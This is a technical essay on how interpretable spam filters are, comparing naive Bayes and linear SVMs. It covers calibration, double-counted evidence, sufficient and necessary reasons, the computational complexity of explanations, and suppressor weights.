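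Robinson's formula also has hand-set constants, which he recommends choosing by testing. Unlike with Graham's constants, a reader can say what these represent (an assumed probability and the weight given to it), and their influence fades as the counts grow. According to Peters (2002), in *Introducing myself*, the SpamBayes developers eventually removed all of Graham's biases, including the doubling and the limits. So a naive Bayes filter can work without the odd constants in Graham's program.

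### Counting the same evidence twice

A filter could produce the wrong final probability even if every entry in its table were accurate. Graham's table gave "sex" a value of .97 and "sexy" a value of .99, and he wrote that a message containing both, with no other evidence, would have a 99.97% chance of being spam. The calculation multiplies the odds, about 32 to 1 for "sex" and 99 to 1 for "sexy", to get about 3,200 to 1.

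If every message containing "sexy" also contained "sex", finding both words would be no more informative than finding "sexy" alone, so the probability should stay at .99. The filter would overstate the odds by a factor of about 32. Its probability would imply an error in about one such message in 3,200, when the true rate would be one in 100. In real mail the two words don't always appear together, but they are hardly independent.

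Graham also printed the fifteen strongest tokens from an advertisement that his spam filter had missed. "Perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting" were all at .01, the lowest value allowed, because Graham and the people who wrote to him often wrote about programming languages. The filter therefore counted the message's programming subject in its favour four times. "Morris", the name of a friend of his, was also at .01. Converted to log-odds, the fifteen values add up to about −35.3, or odds of roughly 2 quadrillion to 1 that the message was legitimate.

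The formatting of web pages caused the same trouble for SpamBayes. Peters noted that a message containing the codes for both a line break and a paragraph is no more likely to be spam than a message with the line break alone. But each code had a very high spam probability, and counting several of them caused errors in almost every combining rule he had tried. The developers had to keep most of this formatting out of the filter's input. They could do so only because they knew why the codes went together. Nobody could have learned this from the entries, because each one comes from counting a single token and doesn't record how often that token appears with any other. A support vector machine sets its weights jointly, so it can allow for such overlaps.

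Peters also tested Graham's combining rule on meaningless input. He generated 50 random "probabilities", spread evenly between 0 and 1, combined them and repeated this 5,000 times. In 4,132 cases the result was below .05 or above .95, as the mathematics predicts. The log-odds of each random value have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the sum of fifty has a standard deviation of about 12.8, and the result falls between .05 and .95 only if that sum is between −2.94 and +2.94. The test is slightly unfair to Graham, since fifty accurate and independent pieces of evidence would justify near certainty in most cases, but the rule produces the same near certainty from noise.

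### The right class with the wrong probability

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, explained how filters built this way could work so well. A naive Bayes classifier can make good decisions with bad probabilities because, if it simply picks the more probable class, its estimate only has to be on the correct side of one half. If a message's true probability of being spam is .51 and the classifier estimates .99, the estimate is badly wrong, but "spam" is still the best answer.

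They worked through a case in which two features, A and B, are always identical, and a third, C, is independent of them. Half of the examples belong to each class. Let p be the probability of spam given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The correct rule, which ignores B, is to choose spam when

q > 1 − p

Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses spam when

q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

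With p = .9 and q = .7, the true probability of spam is about .955 and naive Bayes gives .995, so both rules choose spam. With p = .6 and q = .35, the true probability is .45 but naive Bayes gives .55, so it wrongly chooses spam. This happens only when A and C favor opposite classes with nearly equal strength. If every combination of p and q were equally likely, the two rules would disagree in slightly less than 10% of cases.

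Domingos and Pazzani also proved that naive Bayes makes the best possible decision for an example exactly when its estimate and the true probability favour the same class, or when the true probability is one half. They showed that this condition holds in half the volume of the space of possible values, whereas accurate probabilities require independence, which holds in only a vanishing fraction of it. Covering half the space is not very reassuring by itself, because the calculation treats the true probability as unrelated to the estimate, and a coin toss would also be right half the time.

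Their experiments are better evidence. On 28 standard data sets, none of them e-mail, naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 77.2% for a leading decision-tree program, 77.6% for a method that compares new examples with stored ones and 76.2% for a program that learns rules. Many of the data sets had strong dependence between features, but the amount of dependence hardly predicted how well naive Bayes did against the others. On one set of chess endgames, it scored 88.0% and the decision trees 99.2%, although the average dependence between pairs of features was among the lowest measured.

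This defence works less well for a spam filter. It applies when both kinds of error are equally bad, so that the threshold is one half, but Graham blocked a message only if its estimated probability of spam was above 0.9, and Sahami and colleagues only if it was above 0.999. At these thresholds the size of the estimate matters. If the true probability is 0.51 and the estimate is 0.99, Graham's filter blocks a message it should let through.

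Sahami and colleagues preferred naive Bayes to hand-written rules partly because it supplied a probability, which they needed to weigh the two kinds of error, but the independence assumption made them doubt that probability's accuracy. A threshold chosen by looking at the filter's output can work well, but a threshold of 99.9% does not mean that only one blocked message in a thousand will be legitimate.

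A reader can test a filter's probabilities by checking their *calibration*, which is how well they agree with observed frequencies. Of all the messages to which a filter gives a probability of about .9, roughly nine in ten should be spam. Graham remarked that it hardly mattered where he put his threshold, because few messages ended up in the middle of the range. This is convenient for sorting mail, but it leaves few messages for checking calibration there. Errors at the ends can still reveal poor calibration. If a filter gives a spam message a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of being spam, as Graham's rule could, no realistic number of correct decisions could bring the error rate down to the stated probability.

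Peters (2002), in *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*, replaced Graham's rule with an averaging rule, Robinson's first suggestion before the chi-square method. He tested both on 20,000 legitimate and 13,750 spam messages. Missed spam stayed at 28 and false positives went from four to five, so the decisions were almost equally good. The scores, however, were much more spread out. Peters published the number of messages at each level, which makes it possible to compare the scores with what the messages actually were:

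| Score under the averaging rule | Legitimate messages | Spam messages | Share that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 to .30 | 256 | 3 | 1% |
| .30 to .40 | 87 | 6 | 6% |
| .40 to .50 | 21 | 17 | 45% |
| .50 to .60 | 1 | 42 | 98% |
| .60 to .70 | 3 | 155 | 98% |

Nearly every message that scored around .55 was spam, though such a score suggests roughly even odds. The averaging rule produced scores too close to .5, whereas Graham's rule had produced scores too close to 0 or 1. This difference was barely visible in their error rates.

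Robinson describes his later chi-square score as an abstract indicator of how far a message departs from a random collection of words, and does not claim that it is a probability. He calls the calculations behind naive Bayes "technically invalid" for words that are not independent. He is honest about this, but he gives up part of what Graham was arguing for. The improved filters produce a score, and users have to learn from experience what .8 means. Unlike SpamAssassin's points, that score at least comes from applying a published formula to counts.

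### Too many entries, and entries that help by accident

Even with perfect probabilities, the table would be too large to read. Reading Graham's 187,000 tokens at one per second would take 52 hours. Most of the entries would also be rather uninformative. Jim Bublitz, another programmer in the discussion with Robinson, extracted 169,378 tokens from 24,000 messages and found that 89% had appeared only in spam or only in legitimate mail. His program kept tokens that occurred just once, so many of these entries must have been based on very little evidence. Bublitz thought that the remaining 11%, mostly common words, still contributed much to the filter's decisions. Those tokens make a more useful list, but there are over 18,000 of them.

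Some entries have a clear numerical meaning but no other. "Qvp0045" had a spam probability of .99 in Graham's first table, and a person can check the count behind it without knowing why the string was in the mail. Ordinary words can mislead in a different way, because one number covers all their uses. The .96 for "offers" accurately summarized Graham's mail but was a poor guide to either "special offers", which he expected to get .99, or "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers"), which he expected to get .1 or less.

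Some words help the filter for the wrong reason. "Republic" had a high value largely because of Nigerian scams, but it helped to catch a different kind of spam. Graham called this an accident, and said such accidents were common and had an "uncanny tendency" to push in the right direction. He thought this one was not entirely a coincidence, since dubious business proposals often involve poorer countries, which are more likely to have "republic" in their names. This may be true, but he worked it out after seeing the result. For "republic", the table gives only its frequency in each collection, so a reader who wants to know whether the word will still be useful next year has to supply a theory of why it worked.

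### Which kinds of transparency naive Bayes has

Naive Bayes has a high degree of algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, though Graham's hand-tuned constants reduce it somewhat. The learner fits the frequency of each token in each class, whereas a user wants few mistakes. Domingos and Pazzani's condition explains why fitting these frequencies often leads to few mistakes, but they note that the condition generally can't be checked on a test sample, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

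The filter's decomposability is good but uneven. A person can state exactly what each entry means if they know how the program counts and what it assumes about the share of spam. How much the entry explains depends on the token. Domingos and Pazzani cite a 1990 report by Kononenko that doctors found naive Bayes intuitive and easy to understand. But doctors already know what a symptom is, while nobody knows anything comparable about "qvp0045". The final figure is the weakest part. A person can say how the program calculated it, but should check it against real mail before reading it as the probability that the message is spam.

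Simulatability is good for a single message but poor for the whole filter. The formula's simplicity doesn't help with the whole filter, because nearly all of what distinguishes Graham's filter from others is in its table of learned numbers.

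## What counts as an explanation of a single decision?

For a reader who knows every number in a filter's table, the full calculation explains why a particular message went to the spam folder. But it can run to hundreds of terms, and it doesn't directly show whether a single word made the difference. Researchers have studied several shorter explanations, which list what each token contributed, identify changes that would have reversed the decision, or find a few tokens that were enough to guarantee it. In a naive Bayes filter, all of these come from the same sum, but they can draw attention to different words.

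### Weighing the evidence

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, uses that phrase for the quantity that a token adds to a filter's log-odds:

W(H : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Here H is a hypothesis, such as "this message is spam", and E is a piece of evidence, such as the word "madam". Adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds of H gives the final log-odds. Good argues that the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. He also wants weights to add up. The logarithm above is the only measure that meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

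Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where they added up such weights on printed sheets. Turing named the unit for logarithms to base 10 a "ban". A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which multiplies the odds by roughly 5/4. Good describes it as about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. The word "madam" contributed 20 decibans to Graham's atypical spam message, which the filter classified as spam by a margin of about a seventh of a deciban.

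Adding the weights this way again requires conditional independence. Otherwise the weight of the second piece of evidence depends on the first. Suppose again that the words are "sexy" and "sex", and that every message containing "sexy" also contains "sex". If we count "sexy" first, it gets 20 decibans and "sex" gets none. If we count "sex" first, it gets 15 and "sexy" gets the remaining 5. The filter gives "sexy" 20 and "sex" 15. Its list of contributions correctly records its own calculation, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit between overlapping pieces of evidence.

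People have nonetheless found such lists useful. According to Kohavi (1996), Kononenko's doctors found naive Bayes easy to understand when they saw the log probabilities as evidence adding up for each class. The lecture notes *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier* use "evidence balance sheets", which itemise the observed features, and describe these sheets as making the model's inferences transparent. The idea also extends to boosting, which combines the votes of a series of classifiers, each trained to concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In 1998, Ridgeway and colleagues found a way to rewrite a boosted naive Bayes score as weights of evidence. Viaene, Derrig and Dedene (2004) applied this method to insurance claims in *A case study of applying boosting naive Bayes to claim fraud diagnosis*, partly for its explanatory power.

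A *nomogram* presents the same information as a chart. An invented example from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, is small enough to show how it works. A university uses naive Bayes to decide whom to admit, based on four yes-or-no features. Converting their error rates for each feature into log-odds gives this table:

| Feature | Contribution if yes | Contribution if no | Gap |
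|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades | +2.18 | −3.39 | 5.57 |
| Work experience | +2.26 | −3.11 | 5.38 |
| First-time applicant | +1.25 | −0.98 | 2.23 |
| Passed the entrance exam | +0.98 | −0.35 | 1.33 |

Every applicant starts at −0.85, and the university admits those whose final score is zero or above. The nomogram has one horizontal line per feature, with "yes" and "no" marked at their contributions on a shared scale. A reader adds up the applicant's contributions and looks up the probability on another scale at the bottom. An applicant with four yeses scores 5.83, which corresponds to a probability of .997. The length of each line is the gap in the last column, so the chart also shows how much each feature could change any applicant's score. With four features, the chart shows the whole model, but a chart of Graham's second filter would need 187,000 lines.

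### What would have changed the decision?

Graham's atypical spam cleared the threshold by only 0.031 in log-odds. Seven of its words counted towards spam, and setting the spam probability of any one of them to a neutral .5 would have put the message in the inbox. A ranking by contribution puts "madam", at 4.60, far above "valuable", the weakest of the seven at 1.54, although the decision depended on both.

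Actually deleting a word from the message has a slightly different effect, because Graham's filter always uses the fifteen most telling tokens and would replace the deleted one with a sixteenth. Graham didn't print the sixteenth token, but its value must lie between .1765 and .8235, or it would have taken the place of "valuable" in the list. It could therefore add at most 1.54. The other six words each contributed at least 1.79, so deleting any of them would still have changed the decision. Deleting "valuable" would also have changed it, unless the sixteenth token had a value above about .819.

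The decision was much less close for the spam message whose programming vocabulary got it past Graham's filter. Twelve of its fifteen tokens counted towards legitimate mail, and one would have to neutralise ten of them before the filter called the message spam. The smallest change that reverses a decision therefore shows how secure it was, which is hard to see from a ranking of words.

It also depends on which changes one allows. A spammer could have got the atypical message through just by adding one word with a value below .1765. That word would have pushed "valuable" off the list and counted as evidence against spam. A search that only considers deletions would miss this change.

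Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use the term *necessary reason* for a minimal set of feature values that can be changed to flip the decision. If the list of fifteen tokens is held fixed, each of the seven spam words is a necessary reason by itself.

### What would have guaranteed it?

Shih and colleagues proposed a different kind of explanation, now usually called a *sufficient reason*. They called it a PI-explanation, after the "prime implicants" of logic. It is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same decision for every input that has them, whatever its other features are. Removing any value from the set would break this guarantee.

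Naive Bayes has a simple method for finding an explanation. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, illustrate it with a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. It classifies a listener who likes only the first and third stations as young, with log-odds of 2.56.

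For each station, we work out how far the total would fall if the listener's answer were the one least favourable to "young". These gaps are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. The third is zero because liking that station already counts against being young. If every answer were the least favourable, the total would be 2.56 − 14.82, or −12.26. To guarantee "young", we must hold fixed some answers whose gaps add up to more than 12.26. We add the gaps from largest to smallest and pass 12.26 after two, since 6.43 + 5.90 = 12.33. Anyone who likes the first station and dislikes the second will be classified as young, whatever they think of the other two.

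Taking the answers with the largest gaps first always finds a sufficient reason with the fewest possible items. Each answer adds exactly one item to the explanation, so replacing a chosen answer with one that has a larger gap leaves the explanation the same size and still sufficient. If some answers added more to the explanation's size than others, finding the smallest explanation would be the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem of packing items with different weights and values.

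The reason leaves out the third station, although the listener's liking for it lowered the log-odds by 2.83 and was the strongest evidence that the listener was old. A list of contributions would include it, so someone who wants to know whether the classifier overlooked something will probably prefer the list.

The university's classifier works the same way. If all four features are "no", the total is −8.68, so a set of "yes" features guarantees admission if its gaps add up to at least 8.68. An applicant with four yeses has three sufficient reasons, the same ones that Shih and colleagues list: grades and work experience (10.94); work experience, being a first-time applicant and passing the exam (8.94); and grades, being a first-time applicant and passing the exam (9.13).

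Shih and colleagues also define a *minimum-cardinality explanation*. For a positive decision, this is the smallest set of the original "yes" answers that still leads to that decision when all other answers are "no". For the same applicant, the set is grades and work experience. They prove that these explanations match the shortest sufficient reasons if changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn a positive decision negative, as here.

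Two kinds of explanation gave different results for a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. One Republican had voted yes seven times, and a minimum-cardinality explanation needed only three of those yes votes, because it takes his no votes for granted. A sufficient reason has to hold however the votes outside it had gone. The two shortest had nine votes each, and one of them consisted of four yes votes and five no votes.

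This strictness is a problem for text because the definition lets every feature vary, including thousands of words that a message didn't contain. Graham's atypical spam would have reached the inbox if it had also contained "describe". A sufficient reason would therefore have to include the absence of "describe", "continuation" and a great many other words, as well as the spam words the message contained, and few readers would find that helpful. If only the fifteen listed words could vary, and an absent word counted as neutral, the message would have exactly one sufficient reason, consisting of all seven spam words.

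### How hard is it to find an explanation?

Marques-Silva and colleagues' method takes log-linear time, so the work, nearly all of which is sorting, grows only slightly faster than the number of features. After finding one sufficient reason, the method can find each further one just as quickly.

Shih and colleagues had used a slower method. They first compiled the classifier into a *decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and merges branches that lead to the same remaining decisions. Once the diagram is built, many questions are easy to answer, such as how many possible inputs the classifier would accept. But building it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

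Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It turns the list into a naive Bayes classifier with one yes-or-no feature per number, where a yes adds the number to the log-odds and a no subtracts it. Reversing all the answers reverses the sign of the total, so if no equal split exists, no total is zero and exactly half of all inputs score above zero. If a split does exist, some inputs score exactly zero and fewer than half score above it. The inputs that score above zero are easy to count from the diagram, so a fast way to build the diagram would also solve the splitting problem quickly. That problem is NP-complete (among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check).

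Marques-Silva and colleagues also found this difference in practice when they trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets. The compiler finished its diagrams for only 9 of them within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, while their own program listed a million sufficient reasons for a decision in at most 12 seconds. The compiler's task is larger because the diagram describes the classifier's response to every possible input, which is far more than one needs to explain one decision.

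In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They asked how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about a decision when all features are yes-or-no. Naive Bayes with such features is a linear model, so their results for linear models apply to it.

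| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder than NP |
| Does this set of values guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values would the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

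CoNP-complete problems are about as hard as NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are probably harder. The first three rows support the common belief about linear models and neural networks. The last row doesn't, although Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models but not, under standard assumptions, for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall.

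Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the questions chosen, that it is based on the worst case, and that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. A fast algorithm helps someone who wants an explanation, but the explanation may still be long or hard to understand.

The choice of scale also affects how hard an explanation is to compute. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features. A feature's score is how much learning its value changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which one could learn the features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the features are independent, the scores are exactly as hard to compute as the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for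 a linear sum but #P-hard for the probability that a naive Bayes classifier produces.

Naive Bayes log-odds are a linear sum, so on that scale a token's SHAP score is its contribution minus its average contribution. This makes a message's log-odds easy to divide among its tokens, although dividing its probability exactly is intractable. Good's paper also gives a reason to prefer the log-odds. A rise in probability from 1/2 to 3/4 is the same size as one from 3/4 to 1, but the first triples the odds, while the second requires certainty.

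Van den Broeck and colleagues show that SHAP scores become harder to compute when features are not independent. If features are independent only within each class, as naive Bayes assumes, computing the scores is NP-hard even for a function that returns the value of one variable.

### Reasons that almost always hold

More recent work tries to make sufficient reasons shorter by relaxing the guarantee. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model says yes if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is a yes, every sufficient reason needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if the first is a yes and coin tosses decide the rest, the model says yes with probability above .999999. For most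 purposes, naming only the first feature is a better explanation than listing 251.

The same approach helps explain the decision on Graham's atypical spam. The words "madam", "promotion" and "republic" don't guarantee that decision, but they produce it more than nine times in ten if each of the other twelve listed words is equally likely to be present or absent.

Finding the smallest such reason for an exact probability is hard even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that allowing the probability to vary a little makes the problem manageable. They doubt that a rejected loan applicant would care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. Their method ranks the features by how much they support the decision, adds them in that order, and uses random samples to estimate when the probability is high enough.

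The weakness of this method is that it chooses words by coin toss. Real messages contain only a tiny share of the words in a filter's table, and some of those words tend to occur together, so a reason that holds for 95% of random combinations of words may hold for more or less than 95% of actual mail.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare reasons for a single decision with reasons that apply to a model's decisions in general. They prove that the general kind can be much easier to find. Fixing one more feature can weaken the reason for a single decision. In Graham's message, for example, requiring the word "sorry" to be present makes a spam verdict less likely. On average over all inputs, fixing more features never weakens the reason, so a program can start with all the features and safely discard the unnecessary ones. This method is fast even for neural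 networks if a fixed dataset stands in for the possible inputs.

For that question, linear models largely lose the advantage they have in Barceló and colleagues' table. But a user who knows which words usually determine how a filter classifies email still doesn't know why it marked a particular invoice as spam.

### One decision with thousands of reasons

Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons for the classification of that Republican. Marques-Silva and colleagues examined 94,174 decisions and found an average of about 29,200 sufficient reasons per decision. The true average may be higher, because they stopped counting at a million. If a decision has thousands of correct explanations, it seems odd to call any one of them *the* explanation.

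Graham's mail suggests that a decision can have many sufficient reasons simply because there was more than enough evidence. In his "boring" example, all fifteen tokens had a value of .99. With the same simplification as before, any one of them is enough to exceed the threshold, so the message has fifteen sufficient reasons of one word each, and all fifteen words would have to be neutralised to get it through the filter. The atypical message has a single sufficient reason made up of seven words, and neutralising any one of them would flip the decision.

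One way to choose among sufficient reasons is to count how often each feature value appears across all of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues used these counts to assess SHAP and Anchor, a program that looks for feature values that nearly always lead to the same decision. Both usually picked common values, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation contained none of the most common ones. The researchers consider such explanations less trustworthy. This seems too harsh as a general rule, since a sufficient reason of uncommon values guarantees the decision just as well as any other.

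Ji and Darwiche describe the *complete reason* for a decision, a single logical condition from which all the sufficient and necessary reasons follow. For the applicant with four yeses, it is "good grades and work experience, or either of these together with being a first-time applicant and passing the exam". So no single change would have led to rejection, but any two changes would have, except failing the exam and not being a first-time applicant.

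So the explanation is unique in this sense, though written out in full it could contain thousands of alternatives. For naive Bayes, a much shorter form is enough, because the gaps and the total they must reach (here four numbers and 8.68) determine every sufficient reason. Anyone with these numbers can check a proposed reason by addition, but a person who receives only one of the reasons can't make that check. If the university told the applicant that grades, first-time status and the exam had guaranteed admission, that would be true, but the applicant might conclude that work experience hardly mattered, when it contributed more than any other feature.

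## What changes when a support vector machine sets the weights?

Like naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine (SVM) classifies a message by adding up one weight for each word, adding a starting value and checking whether the total is above zero. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts, whereas an SVM chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

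SVMs came to spam filtering soon after the first Bayesian filters. In *Support vector machines for spam categorization* (1999), Drucker and colleagues compared them with Ripper (which learns rules), Rocchio (which compares a message with an average of each class) and boosted decision trees. They used one dataset limited to the 1,000 best features and another with over 7,000. SVMs did best when the features recorded only presence or absence. SVMs and boosted trees were both accurate and classified new mail fast enough, but SVMs took much less time to train.

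### How the learner finds a boundary

We can treat a message as a point x with one coordinate per word, which is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Its score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the weights of the words present and b is the starting value. The points with a score of zero form the boundary between the two classes. If one boundary separates the spam from the legitimate mail, usually infinitely many others do too.

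The textbook chapter *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (2009) describes an SVM as a "large-margin classifier". An SVM picks the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. If we require every spam message to score at least +1 and every legitimate one at most −1, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The widest strip therefore comes from the smallest weights that meet the requirement.

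Real mail rarely separates perfectly, so the learner lets messages miss the required score at a price. The amount by which message i misses is its *slack*, ξᵢ. Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, give the standard form of the problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (ξ₁ + … + ξₘ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

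Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A message with a slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the strip, and one with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side. A person chooses C, which sets how heavily slack is penalized. A high C makes the learner fit the training mail closely even if that takes large weights.

The quantity to be minimised is *convex*, meaning that its value at the average of two candidate solutions is never higher than the average of its values at the two. The term ½‖w‖² is shaped like a bowl. Each message's slack is zero while the message meets its target and rises in a straight line once it doesn't. The sum of such functions has no second dip where a search could get stuck. The bowl also curves upwards in every direction, so only one set of weights gives the lowest value. Two people who train on the same mail with the same C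 will therefore get the same weights, even if they use different programs.

An SVM therefore has algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. It has no simple formula for each weight, as naive Bayes does, so the program has to search for the weights. But we know what criterion the weights must meet and that the program can find weights that meet it.

### Weights that depend on one another

The smallest example needs two messages, one spam and one legitimate, where only the spam contains "sexy". The legitimate message scores b, which must be at most −1, and the spam scores w + b, which must be at least +1. The smallest weight w that satisfies both conditions is 2, with b at −1.

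Now suppose the spam also contains "sex". The two weights must still add up to at least 2, but that total can be split in any way. The squares of the weights add up to 4 if the weights are 2 and 0, but only to 2 if both are 1, so the learner gives each word a weight of 1. If ten words always occurred together, each would get a weight of 0.2.

Naive Bayes, by contrast, with the smoothing described earlier, gives each word in the same messages a probability of 2/3 in spam and 1/3 in legitimate mail. Each word therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, however many other words appear with it.

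| Words that always occur together | SVM weight per word | SVM score of the spam | Naive Bayes contribution per word | Naive Bayes probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | +0.69 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.69 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.69 | 99.9% |

The SVM doesn't count the evidence twice, so it avoids the trouble SpamBayes had with web formatting codes, but its weights are harder to interpret. The weight of "sexy" fell from 2 to 1 although its counts stayed the same. A reader who saw only a weight of 0.2 would think the word was a weak sign of spam, even though it separates the classes perfectly in this tiny mailbox. With both words in the vocabulary, the filter also scores new mail differently. A message containing "sexy" but not "sex" scores 0, whereas the one-word filter would have given it +1.

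The weights also depend on C. The weight of 2 is possible only if C is at least 2. If C is 1, training gives a weight of 1 and leaves some slack. Any starting value b between −1 and 0 is then equally good, so b is not unique, although the weights are.

We can still trace an SVM's weights to the mail, though less directly. When the learner finishes, it has also assigned each training message i a number αᵢ between 0 and C, and the weight of a word is

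(sum of α over spam messages containing it) − (sum of α over legitimate messages containing it)

This is a kind of count in which some messages count more than others. Messages that lie safely beyond the strip have an α of zero, so they don't count. The rest are the *support vectors*, which give the method its name. In the example, each message had an α of 2 when there was one word and 1 when there were two. The α values make the weights interdependent, because the learner sets them using all the words in all the messages.

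The formula limits the weights of rare words. If C is 0.1, a word that occurs in three training messages can't have a weight above 0.3. Graham's filter needed Robinson's correction for rare words, but an SVM has a similar limit built in.

Correcting a mislabelled message is harder than with naive Bayes, because you have to retrain the machine, and the weights of words that were not in the message may change too. But deleting a message with an α of zero does not change the classifier.

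The methods for explaining a single decision carry over, because the score is still a sum. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes how to find a sufficient reason for a linear SVM's decision. A program starts with all the feature values and tries to drop them one at a time, using a standard optimisation routine to check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. This takes one call to the routine per feature. So a linear SVM's decisions are about as easy to explain as those of naive Bayes, and the difficult part is saying what its weights mean.

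### Large weights on uninformative words

Sharing credit can make an informative word look weak. A linear classifier can also give a large weight to an uninformative variable, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best linear classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, even though the second sensor records none of the brain signal. Such variables are called *suppressors*.

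In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The class label has a correlation of .83 with the first channel, .04 with the second and .92 with the best combination of both. That combination gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

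They used a different linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis, but they argue that the problem affects a whole class of methods. It is easy to construct a case for a spam filter. Imagine that messages sent through Hotmail end with an advertisement containing the words "free" and "Hotmail", that spam contains "free" once more than legitimate mail does, and that the filter counts occurrences:

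| Message | "free" | "Hotmail" | SVM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, no advertisement | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Spam with advertisement | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Legitimate, no advertisement | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Legitimate with advertisement | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If C is at least 3, the SVM gives "free" a weight of +2 and "Hotmail" a weight of −2. But "Hotmail" occurs in half of the spam and half of the legitimate mail, so a naive Bayes filter that records only whether a word occurs would give it a weight of zero. The SVM's −2 cancels out the "free" in the advertisement and does not mean that Hotmail users rarely send spam.

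The weight still accurately describes the classifier, since deleting "Hotmail" from a message raises its score by 2. Haufe and colleagues call such weights *filters* and distinguish them from *patterns*, which indicate how strongly each feature reflects the quantity the classifier extracts. They prove that, for a single score, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the score, which measures how much the two vary together. In the table, the covariance is 0.5 for "free" and 0 for "Hotmail". In the two-channel example, the pattern is also zero for the uninformative channel.

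Filters and patterns are proportional only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of words. Explaining a linear SVM therefore takes two lists, a filter showing how the classifier weights each word and a pattern showing which words go with spam. In naive Bayes, a single number for each word shows both.

More recent work has found the same problem in explanation methods. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular methods for explaining neural networks return the weights when applied to a linear model, so they also credit suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the subtraction example and makes the same point about common explanation methods. Removing the correlations between features before training does not always avoid the problem. *The effect of whitening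 on explanation performance* (2026) considers several ways of doing this and finds that, with some of them, the suppressor still gets a non-zero weight.

### Burrell's audit of a spam filter

Burrell examined the weights of a linear SVM that classified e-mail using a vocabulary of 1,899 words. "Our" had a weight of 0.50 and "click" 0.46, but "Nigeria" had a weight close to zero. She then tested the filter on a "419" letter, a scam named after a section of the Nigerian criminal code, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune. The filter classified the letter as spam, but let it through after she removed the references to money and the word "please".

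Burrell notes that people recognise spam as belonging to a familiar genre, such as the Nigerian letter or the sales pitch for pills, while the filter adds up the weights of separate words. She concludes that even someone who can see all the weights may not get a satisfying explanation from them, because the filter's procedure doesn't match human reasoning. She counts this mismatch as one of three forms of opacity.

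But the audit itself went rather well. Deleting a word lowers the score by exactly that word's weight, so Burrell could see from the list of weights which deletions would get the letter through. If the filter had been opaque in the ordinary sense, she would have had to guess. She found that its reasons were poor by human standards, a judgment she could make only because she could see them.

The mismatch also has little to do with SVMs, because any filter that uses a bag of words doesn't represent genre. Graham's filter would also have added up separate words in the letter, although it would probably have given "Nigeria" a high spam probability, as it did "republic".

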